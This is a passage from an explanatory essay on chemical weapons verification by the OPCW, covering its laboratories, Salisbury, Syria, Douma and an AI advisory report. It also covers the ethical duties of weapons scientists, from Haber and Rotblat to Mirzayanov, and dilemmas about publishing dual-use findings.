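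The second laboratory guards against random mistakes. If each laboratory wrongly finds an agent in one clean sample in 50, and their errors are independent, both will do so in only one case in 2,500. But a second laboratory cannot reveal that the soil was contaminated before anyone divided it, because both laboratories would correctly report a chemical that was never at the factory. The seals and signatures protect against such contamination only from the moment an inspector takes the sample, so they do not help with soil that a villager or a soldier dug up earlier.

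The OPCW does not say which laboratories work on a case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. But Tuomioja (2013), then Finland's foreign minister, named the Finnish institute in *VERIFIN at forty* as one of four that had analysed samples from Syria for the United Nations.

### How a laboratory loses its place

The outside laboratories are called designated laboratories, and they must keep qualifying for that status. According to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory needs accreditation for the work and must normally take a proficiency test at least once a calendar year. Its three latest grades have to be three As, or two As and a B. Forensic's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes one such test, in which the chemists had 15 days to find any suspect compounds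 in six samples.

After a failure, the OPCW may suspend a laboratory or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending the laboratory real samples. The rule covers the last three tests, so a laboratory that gets one C stays below the standard until it has taken three more, which takes at least 18 months at the current rate of two tests a year.

In March 2026, 29 laboratories in 24 countries were designated to analyse environmental samples, and four of them were suspended. The status report does not identify the four, but only laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania had received a grade below B since 2024. The Polish laboratory earned As in 2023 and 2024 and a C in 2025. Laboratories need a separate designation to analyse blood, urine and other biomedical samples. In Defence Connect's *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons*, the leader of an Australian team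 says a laboratory must pass two consecutive annual tests to gain this designation and loses it if it fails any later test.

The tests have not always resembled real cases. The Livermore exercise responded to the complaint that test samples came in pairs with the blank already marked, so the analyst knew which one to examine. In slides from 2026, Atas describes test sets with a sample, a blank and a control, which is closer to what a laboratory receives in a real case.

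The list of laboratories is also politically useful, because a government that dislikes a finding cannot easily claim that only its rivals know how to do the chemistry. The list includes two laboratories each in the United States, Russia and China and one in Iran, all of which had good recent grades.

### Salisbury and a planted chemical

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British government chemists identified the poison as a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check the identification. Inspectors collected their own samples, and in April the OPCW confirmed the British finding and said the substance was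 very pure, but did not say who had made it.

The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ in the samples and said that Western armies had used BZ. The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied that his own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ into the control sample, as its quality rules required, and this was what the Swiss chemists had found. Blind controls work only if people wait to learn what was added to each sample before they interpret the results. Someone who leaks a laboratory's raw results can make a successful check look like a suppressed discovery.

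The case also tested the general purpose criterion. In 2018 the Novichok agents were in none of the schedules, so no state had to declare them. Using one to poison people was still illegal, because the ban does not depend on the schedules. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add Novichok agents and a group of nerve agents called carbamates to Schedule 1 from June 2020. This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty was signed. It followed two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia.

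### Syria and the meaning of "declared"

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, and the OPCW confirmed that none of the world's declared stockpiles remained. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a whole class of weapons under international inspection. Inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes, but that total covers only the weapons that governments declared.

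Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and under threat of American air strikes. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared weapons at 26 locations, and by mid-2014 it had given up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Attacks with sarin and chlorine continued. OPCW inspectors repeatedly told member states that the Syrian declaration had gaps, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never used before.

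Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that the OPCW planned to visit more than 100 further sites that may have been part of the programme. In May 2026, inspectors confirmed dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026) gives the Syrian count as 54 aerial bombs, similar to those used in a 2017 attack, and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta. The Syrians also found materials for making sarin and detained 18 people.

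The OPCW's council restored Syria's vote in July (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs, the first since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The search was still under way in November, when the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that a team had identified more equipment probably linked to the programme and that Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

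The inspectors had been right that the declaration was incomplete, but they still did not know where the missing bombs were. Better chemistry would not have gained them access, and they found the bombs because the government changed.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The convention provides for challenge inspections to deal with hidden sites. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member state, whether or not the site has been declared, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test ban, by contrast, that treaty's own council must approve an inspection first.

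A procedure called managed access lets the accused government protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The government may cover equipment, remove papers, switch off computers, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. British officials had helped develop this approach by rehearsing inspections at some of their own sensitive military sites. Managed access partly answers Khrushchev's objection that inspectors would be spies.

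No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even in Syria, where the OPCW relied instead on visits that the government had agreed to. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned about a site. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim that they had cleared it, and it might demand an inspection in return. The right to request a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure that, and a procedure that has gone unused for almost three decades gets harder to invoke.

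### Douma

One of those visits led to the worst dispute in the organisation's history. On 7 April 2018 more than 40 people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Yellow gas cylinders lay at two buildings. The OPCW's fact-finding mission reached the site two weeks later, after the government had taken the town. It found no nerve agent. In March 2019 it concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine.

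Objections from two inspectors leaked. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had studied the cylinders and the damage around them, thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would mean that someone had staged the scene. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, complained that managers had altered the first draft of an interim report. He believed the altered version overstated the evidence for chlorine, because most of the chlorinated compounds in the samples were present only in parts per billion and could have had other sources. According to leaked notes, toxicologists consulted in June 2018 also doubted that chlorine explained the victims' symptoms.

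The organisation's director-general, Fernando Arias, replied in February 2020 after an inquiry into the leaks. He said Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding mission and had worked from incomplete information. Whelan had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done. Arias said the two were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. José Bustani, the organisation's first head, was among those who later called for the dissenters to get a proper hearing.

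Whelan's question about background levels was fair, as it had been for yellow rain. The final report had a better answer than the interim one because it relied partly on wood from the buildings, which contained compounds that form when chlorine reacts with wood. The mission consulted outside engineers about the cylinders, and they reached the opposite conclusion from Henderson.

The OPCW gave its fullest reply in January 2023. Its fact-finding missions could determine only whether an attack had taken place, but in June 2018 the member states had voted, over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW identify those responsible. Its new investigation team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people. The team also examined and rejected the theory that the attack was staged.

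Several kinds of evidence now make the case for an air attack considerably stronger than the case against it. But Arias's inquiry was about a breach of confidentiality and did not settle the engineering dispute. The OPCW would have been more persuasive if it had published a detailed technical answer in 2019, when the first document leaked, and had not mentioned the dissenters' rank and attendance.

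### Advice on AI and chemistry

The convention also created a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts, who advise the director-general on developments that could affect the ban. The board sets up temporary groups on particular subjects, including one on chemical forensics, which includes using impurities to trace where a chemical came from. OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting* (2025) records that this group met at VERIFIN in June 2025.

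Another group, with 15 members from 14 countries, studied artificial intelligence throughout 2025. The European Union and the United States funded its work, and it held a meeting in Shanghai at China's invitation. Its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March and made 16 recommendations.

The group's main worry is that a practical obstacle to making chemical weapons could disappear. The work has always required ingredients, equipment and skills that chemists learn at the bench and seldom write down. AI programs can now suggest ways to make a molecule, and others can propose new molecules, including toxic ones. Cloud laboratories carry out experiments that customers design online, and the group cites a count of 15 organisations that offer such services. In "self-driving" laboratories, software also chooses the next experiment. The group concludes that these changes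 could reduce the skill required and weaken the usual signs of a weapons programme. It recommends that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs for governments, such as unusual patterns of queries on a chemical design platform.

A state would still need the ingredients and somewhere to work with them, and the group notes that automated laboratories remain most common in advanced research. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, by the anonymous blogger osint4cbrne, argues that AI companies' safety tests of their models examine biological risks in detail but mostly neglect chemical ones. If so, nobody has a good measure of how much the models help with chemical weapons.

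The report also proposes ways for inspectors to use AI. The most developed proposal is a system that would convert states' old and new declarations into searchable data, translate them and flag inconsistencies, with a human expert checking each record. Others include models that help identify chemicals from their spectra and simulated plants for training inspectors. The group wants the designated laboratories to help judge the spectral models and someone independent to verify the models' claimed performance. The obvious way would be to give a model the same blind-sample tests that human chemists have to pass.

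Better processing of declarations could expose a cheating government whose figures do not add up from one year to the next. It would have been less useful against Assad's government, which left its bombs out of its declaration. The group's suggestion of using AI to search satellite images and other public information is more promising for such cases. If the search found a suspicious building, a government would still have to decide whether to request a challenge inspection, which would be the first.

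## The duties of the individual scientist

No inspector had found the Novichok nerve agents when the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed them in a Moscow newspaper in 1992, and his government put him on trial. Other scientists with such knowledge have served their state, left the work, or stayed and argued about how to use what they knew.

### Haber and national service

Fritz Haber directed a chemistry institute in Berlin when the First World War began. He had already developed a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which gave Germany fertiliser and explosives. He put his institute at the army's disposal and followed the maxim "In peace for mankind, in war for the fatherland".

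Haber helped direct the preparation of the troops who released 150 tons of chlorine along six kilometres of front near Ypres, Belgium, on 22 April 1915. The gas reportedly killed about 1,000 soldiers and injured about 5,000. By late 1917, some 1,500 people at his institute were working on poison gas and gas masks.

Haber never expressed regret for his work on gas, which he called humane because he believed it could end the war before artillery killed millions more. But the German army had too few reserves at Ypres to exploit the breakthrough, and its enemies were using gas within months. By one count, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured 1.3 million by the end of the war. Haber himself recognized that gas could shorten the war only if Germany won before the other side caught up. In 1917 he told General Ludendorff that mustard gas made sense only if Germany could win within a year.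 The army used it that July, and a year later France was making its own.

### Leaving Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat joined the American bomb project because he feared that Germany would build the weapon first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's head, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year it became clear that Germany had given up its own bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

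The security service then produced a thick file in which it accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could prove that much of the file was invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but ordered him to tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife in Poland, so his departure could not encourage anyone else at Los Alamos to follow him.

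Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide. This is one man's recollection, 40 years later, of people who had made the opposite choice. He also wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if the same situation arose again.

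### Arguing from inside

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a secret paper on how to use the bomb. Their chairman, James Franck, had served with the German gas troops at Ypres. The paper, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), said that scientists could once disclaim responsibility for the use of their discoveries, but could no longer do so because nuclear weapons were so much more dangerous than earlier inventions.

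Most of the paper concerned strategy. The basic physics was common knowledge, so secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years. A larger stock of bombs would not make it safe either, because an enemy who feared being outnumbered might strike first. Only international control could prevent an arms race, and that required trust. If the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would doubt its sincerity when it proposed a ban. The committee therefore suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

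The Franck Report also argued that if international control was going to fail, the United States should delay even a demonstration of the bomb, because the arms race would begin as soon as others knew that it worked. For a control system, the report proposed either rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined.

The physicist Leo Szilard, a member of the committee, also organised a petition to the president. In his first version, which appears in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked for a ruling against any use of the bomb in that phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. He dropped this central demand to win wider support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), allowed for the bomb's use if Japan refused to surrender after learning the peace terms in detail, and 70 people signed it.

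Neither the Franck committee's paper nor the Szilard petition changed the decision to use the bomb. A committee advising President Truman considered the question again on 21 June and found no acceptable alternative. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's note on the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before Hiroshima. Army officials later inked out parts of the Franck committee's paper. The National Archives also hold two lists that sort the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important", many with the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible, though the lists alone do not prove it.

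Szilard had expected his petition to fail, but in his cover letter of July 4, 1945, he wrote that it was important for scientists to go on record however small their chance of influence. He pointed out that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though protest was dangerous in Germany. Scientists in Chicago, he noted, risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

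The Franck committee correctly predicted an arms race. It estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It is far less certain that a demonstration would have led to a ban, since Stalin might have built a bomb anyway.

### Is science neutral?

Scientists who want to avoid these choices often say that knowledge is neutral and that only those who apply it are responsible. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, accepted part of this. Briggle explains in *Bethe, Hans* that Bethe considered knowledge good in itself and thought pure research should continue even if someone might misuse it. He believed the time to object was when people proposed to turn the knowledge into a device.

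In *The moral responsibilities of scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) argues that scientists' professional responsibilities, such as upholding the ethical standards of science, do not cancel or reduce the general responsibilities that everybody has. If scientists refuse to think about the consequences of their work, someone else has to do it for them, and those outsiders would need the power to interfere with research. Scientists who value their freedom therefore have a practical reason to accept the responsibility. In *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, Douglas (2021) reports that recent statements on research ethics tie scientific freedom to social responsibility.

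Her standard does not require scientists to foresee everything. Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* restates it in everyday terms, calling scientists negligent if they fail to consider plausible harms and reckless if they see them and do nothing. The chemists who first isolated chlorine in the eighteenth century could not have foreseen its use as a weapon at Ypres, so the neutrality argument protects them completely. A chemist who made ammonia from air in 1910 could have known that it would help a country at war, since explosives already depended on nitrates, though the benefit to farming was a strong reason to continue. The neutrality argument does not protect Haber at all in 1915, because he intended the harm.

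The philosopher John Forge goes further and holds that all weapons research is wrong. In *The Morality of weapons research*, he argues that engineers share responsibility for the uses of the tools they design, and that no weapon is inherently defensive. A design also lasts much longer than the war that prompted it, so the designer cannot restrict it to a good cause. The atomic bomb fits this argument. Many of its designers wanted to deter Hitler, but the United States used it on Japan after Germany's defeat, and both superpowers then built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

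Forge accepted in his earlier article that the duty was not absolute. In a later exchange about AI in weapons, *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), he argued that a moral person must not do weapons research. Jai Galliott replied that a blanket ban lacks nuance and would have unintended consequences.

The hardest case for Forge is 1941, when physicists had reason to think that Germany might get the bomb first. If they had all refused to work on a bomb and Germany had built one, the harm could have been enormous. Forge can answer that Germany failed, but nobody could have known in 1941 that it would. His argument is more convincing once the emergency has passed, as it had when Rotblat left.

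### If I don't, someone else will

Bethe publicly opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and then helped to build it. He later explained that somebody else would have worked on it if he had not, and said he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

One can test this argument by comparing what happens with and without the scientist. Suppose an institute asks a chemist to lead the development of a new nerve agent. The project has a 60 per cent chance of success if she leads it. If she refuses, the institute has an 80 per cent chance of finding someone equally good and a 20 per cent chance of having to settle for someone with only a 30 per cent chance of success. Without her, the project's chance of success is therefore (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.3), or 54 per cent.

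| What she does | Chance that the government gets the weapon |
|---|---|
| Works on it and says nothing | 60% |
| Refuses, and others take her place as above | 54% |
| Works on it, with a 10% chance of persuading the government to cancel it | 54% |
| Refuses along with so many others that the chance of an equal replacement falls to 20% | 36% |

Her refusal lowers the chance by 6 percentage points. If the finished weapon would kill 10,000 people, she saves 600 lives on average. "Someone else would do it" is mostly true here, but her choice still makes a difference. The third row shows that, to justify staying by the same calculation, she would have to believe she had at least a one in ten chance of stopping a project that she is also helping to succeed.

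The argument that someone else would do the work anyway fits junior staff better than leaders. Los Alamos finished the bomb without Rotblat. Haber was harder to replace, though the evidence is mixed. France had fired toxic irritant grenades in August 1914, and Germany had a committee on chemical weapons before he joined it. Some accounts say he proposed the chlorine cloud, while 1914-1918-online says Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German general staff, proposed it to him. But most senior officers distrusted gas, and few chemists could have built such a large organisation so quickly. Without Haber, gas would probably still have reached the battlefield, but later and on a smaller scale.

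The calculation ignores what the chemist would do with her time instead. Rotblat moved into medical physics, and his later work on fallout and his part in founding Pugwash may have mattered more than anything he could have done at Los Alamos. It also ignores what her successor would otherwise have worked on. And she has to estimate the probabilities herself, when a salary and an interesting problem give her reasons to overestimate both her replaceability and her influence.

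It also treats her own act as just one more cause of the outcome. The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked this view in 1973 with a similar example. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If he declines, a more zealous man will take it. If only outcomes matter, George should accept. Williams objected that George would then have to set aside the convictions that make his life his own. Bethe saw the point but gave it less weight. Asked whether it was right to join an immoral project because others would do the work anyway, he said no, but added that refusing would save only his own soul: "My refusal does not save the world."

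### What staying inside can buy

Bethe believed that scientists who worked on weapons earned the right to be heard about them, and his career is probably the best evidence for this. *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005) describes how he joined Eisenhower's scientific advisory committee in 1957, pressed for a study of whether a test ban was feasible, and chaired the group that carried it out. The Geneva talks of 1958 followed. In the 1960s he sat on a secret panel on missile defence, and he drew on that work for a 1968 article opposing such defences, which he and Garwin published after a security review.

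The hydrogen bomb is the main case against Bethe. He first joined the work hoping to prove the weapon impossible. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that could work, and Bethe then spent more than a year at Los Alamos helping to develop it because he assumed that the Soviets would find it too. In 1954 he called the weapon a calamity and admitted that he had cooperated as well as he could. Working inside the program had not helped him stop it. He and the other opponents might have failed from outside too, since, according to Sakharov's memoirs, the Soviet leadership would never have considered an agreement to forgo the weapon.

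Governments can also withdraw access. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, lost his position as an adviser in 1954 after recommending against the hydrogen bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Bethe attended the Geneva talks only as an adviser, because opponents of a test ban objected to giving him a larger role. An adviser who knows he may lose his position for dissenting has a reason to postpone his objections, and may never make them.

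Scientists have also influenced policy without sitting on a government panel. In the late 1960s the army planned to put nuclear-armed anti-missile interceptors near Chicago. According to Gronlund, scientists at the nearby Argonne laboratory gave local campaigners fact sheets and talks, so Pentagon officials who came to explain the plan met a well-informed and angry audience. The government cancelled the system in March 1969. Bethe's expertise and the local protests both worked against the system, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

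His friends wrote the most detailed account of his influence, and such accounts are rarely written about scientists who stayed inside for decades and achieved nothing. The argument for staying is reasonable when a scientist can name a decision that is still open and a person who will listen. If the argument is only that someone decent should be involved, it would justify taking part in almost anything.

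### When thousands share the work

Large weapons programmes divide the work so finely that few participants feel responsible for the result. Haber's role was large, but when a German parliamentary committee examined the gas war in the early 1920s, he said that his superior, Falkenhayn, was responsible for any breach of international law. He also argued that the treaties forbade shells filled only with poison, whereas the Ypres gas had come from cylinders.

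Dividing the work reduces how much each person controls, but not what each person knows. A technician who tests gas masks has less power to stop an attack than the head of the institute, and so deserves less blame. But the technician's blame does not shrink because the institute hires another hundred people. In *The moral terrain of science*, Douglas (2014) asks whether a duty falls on the individual or on the community, and whether it is a minimum that everyone must meet or an ideal. Under this scheme, not being reckless could be a minimum for each scientist, while a community might owe its members training and a safe way to raise concerns.

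Scientists can also have more influence together than alone, as the last row of the table shows. In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote the pledge to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, and its 6,500 signatures got wide press coverage. Gronlund, who helped to report the results at the time, says that opposition from experts damaged the programme politically before President Clinton cancelled it in 1993. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of its purpose.

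During the Cold War, Bethe resisted collective refusal because he thought that scientists who declined weapons work as a group would be setting themselves above elected governments. This objection is serious, but it is weaker against a pledge like the one made in 1985, which left the government free to hire other scientists and Congress free to fund the programme.

In 1995, at 88, Bethe called on scientists in all countries to stop developing and making nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. He wrote that individuals could influence events by "withholding their skills", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark about saving only his own soul. He attributed the change to the end of the Cold War, which he thought had made new weapons unnecessary. The Federation of American Scientists (1995) reported that all but one of the Pugwash Council members at that year's conference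 endorsed his letter. Pugwash had considered such an appeal before but never issued one.

### Mirzayanov's disclosure

Mirzayanov had no group supporting him. He had run the counterintelligence department at the Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons, so protecting its secrets had been his job. In September 1992, less than two weeks after negotiators in Geneva agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention, he and the chemist Lev Fyodorov revealed in *Moscow News* that the programme had produced a nerve agent more powerful than any in the American arsenal. *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas* (Moynihan, 1994), a US senator's statement that reprints an article by the writer David Wise, quotes Mirzayanov's reason: "It occurred to me that I was engaged in a criminal enterprise."

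Security officers arrested Mirzayanov that October. His employer had dismissed him, and his family lived on small grants from human rights groups. When he was arrested, chemical weapons were not on Russia's list of state secrets. The prime minister added them the following March and made the change retroactive. Mirzayanov considered his closed trial unconstitutional, refused to attend it in January 1994, and went back to prison. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that he faced up to eight years.

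Prosecutors dropped the case against Mirzayanov in March 1994, after protests from the American government and from scientific and human rights organisations. He had spent about 40 days in prison. The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov* reports that a court awarded him 30 million roubles, about $15,500, from the prosecutors and his old institute. He lost the money on appeal, according to the same newspaper's *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*.

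His case for disclosure was strong. The programme was secret, the weapon could kill on a large scale, and his government was about to promise the world that it would give up such weapons. He could hardly have complained to his superiors, because they ran the programme. But the disclosure did not lead quickly to controls. The Los Angeles Times article *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994) cites a Russian newspaper's claim that Moscow could legally keep the new agent because it was not on the treaty's lists. The claim was wrong under the general purpose criterion, but the agent stayed off the lists until after the Salisbury poisoning.

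### Codes of conduct

Professional codes are meant to settle some of these questions before a scientist has to face them alone. In 2015 chemists from more than 20 countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines with the support of the OPCW. The following year the American Chemical Society convened the group that wrote the Global Chemists' Code of Ethics. In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, produced a code for biology, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines.

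| Code | What it asks | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Ethical Guidelines | Use chemistry for the benefit of people and the environment; guard materials against theft and misuse; know the law; report misuse to the authorities; supervise junior staff | Nobody directly; it offers elements for other codes |
| Global Chemists' Code of Ethics | Similar duties, with more detail on research, publishing, laboratory safety and security | Nobody directly; employers and chemical societies may adopt it |
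| Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines | Assess risks throughout a project; train staff; weigh risks when sharing results; institutions should provide oversight | Nobody directly; governments and institutions may build it into their own rules |

A university or company that adopts one of these codes as a condition of employment could dismiss someone who breaks it. For weapons work, criminal law matters more. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member state to make the treaty's prohibitions binding on its citizens, so a chemist who makes nerve gas for an attack should be prosecuted rather than referred to an ethics committee. The codes are more useful for lawful research that someone else might misuse.

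Codes of conduct are least useful when the government itself is the offender. Under the Hague Ethical Guidelines, chemists should report misuse to the relevant authorities, but in Mirzayanov's case those authorities arrested him. To protect people like him, a code would need to name someone outside the country they could turn to, and few governments would agree to that.

A code also has no effect on people who don't know about the problem. From the mid-2000s Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, and Malcolm Dando, a biologist and arms control specialist at the University of Bradford, ran seminars for life scientists, first in Britain and then in other countries. They described real experiments with possible military uses and asked whether anyone should have done or published the work, and who should oversee it. In their 2005 paper on the British seminars, they reported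 little sign that participants saw biological weapons as a substantial threat, thought that life science research added to it, or knew the Biological Weapons Convention. The seminars were discussions and not a random survey, so they cannot show exactly how common this ignorance was, but the participants were working university scientists, to whom a code would apply.

Behaviour is harder to study than awareness. In 2009 the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science published a survey of American life scientists. About 15 per cent of respondents said that concern about misuse had already led them to change something in their work, even without official guidelines. The true share may be lower, because most of the scientists who received the questionnaire did not reply, and those already worried about misuse were probably more likely to respond. The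 survey also relied on self-reports.

No published study seems to compare scientists before and after they adopt one of the three codes, or to trace a refusal or a report of misuse to one. The seminars suggest that teaching with real cases should come before adopting a code, because a scientist who has never thought about misuse will not look for one. An adopted code could then help someone who has doubts, since "our rules forbid this" is easier to say to a superior than "I object", and colleagues bound by the same rule are more likely to refuse too.

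## Publishing or withholding dual-use findings

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines ask scientists to weigh the risks before they share results. This is hard because a journal simultaneously reaches people who could use a dangerous finding for defence and people who could use it for harm. Publication matters only for readers who learn something new from it and can act on it. A state weapons laboratory may already know the result, and a lone reader without equipment may be unable to use it.

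Someone else will usually make the same discovery eventually, so withholding it mostly delays its publication. Suppose others would publish it in three years and that, once it is public, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone uses it to kill 100,000 people, while doctors use it to save 400 lives a year. Publication would then cause 1,000 deaths a year on average and save 400 lives, so a three-year delay would save 1,800 lives. If doctors could save 1,400 lives a year, the same delay would lose 1,200. A longer delay increases the gain or loss but does not change which choice is better, unless scientists can tell doctors privately so that they can prepare before everyone else finds out.

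Scientists are also seldom the only ones deciding whether to publish a finding. If ten laboratories have the same result and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of withholding it, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Unless somebody has authority over all of them, the least cautious laboratory can publish the result even if the other nine withhold it.

### Fission in 1939 and 1940

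Leo Szilard, who later organised the petition on the use of the atomic bomb, wanted some nuclear research kept secret even before anyone had discovered fission. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented his idea for a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind.

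In January 1939 Szilard, in New York, learned that uranium atoms could split. A chain reaction was possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the question, that physicists might agree to stop publishing and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. Joliot's team received no cable in the following weeks, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

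Szilard and Fermi's group had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a fuller plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would wait to print them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts.

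Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now". Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, says this was apparently because a letter had already appeared in print. Weart, who used Joliot's and Szilard's papers, found several more reasons. Joliot believed in open science and expected nuclear power long before any bomb. He needed to be first in order to raise money for his research. He doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting, and he thought the manuscripts would leak. American press releases describing a different and harmless effect had also given the French the impression that the main discovery was already public.

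Most of this was reasonable given what Joliot knew. He might have found the plan more believable if Fermi or Bohr had written to him in support of it. But the paper the French published on 22 April convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). In response, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

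The second attempt succeeded in the summer of 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated each paper by mail, released the harmless ones and restricted the rest to a small group of researchers. It promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date, so they would not lose credit.

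American physicists published through a few journals whose editors had agreed to help, so Breit did not need a promise from every laboratory. The war also changed some physicists' minds. Ernest Lawrence, whose Berkeley laboratory had just published a revealing paper, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

The most valuable secret may have been a measurement by Fermi and a student showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this quiet and did so only because George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. German physicists later measured the same property incorrectly and gave up on carbon in favour of a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though a working German reactor would still have been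 far from a bomb. Secrecy also misled America's British allies, who regarded carbon as an unlikely choice too. It did not fully hide the American programme, because Soviet physicists guessed that one existed when well-known names disappeared from the journals.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for flu in humans. Ron Fouchier led one study in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led a similar one at the University of Wisconsin. Nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread this way among mammals. Health officials needed to know that it could, but publishing the details might help someone recreate the altered virus.

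The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended in December 2011 that both teams publish without those details. Only selected scientists would get the full information, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The advice was not binding. But CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the National Institutes of Health, which had funded both studies, accepted it, and that *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

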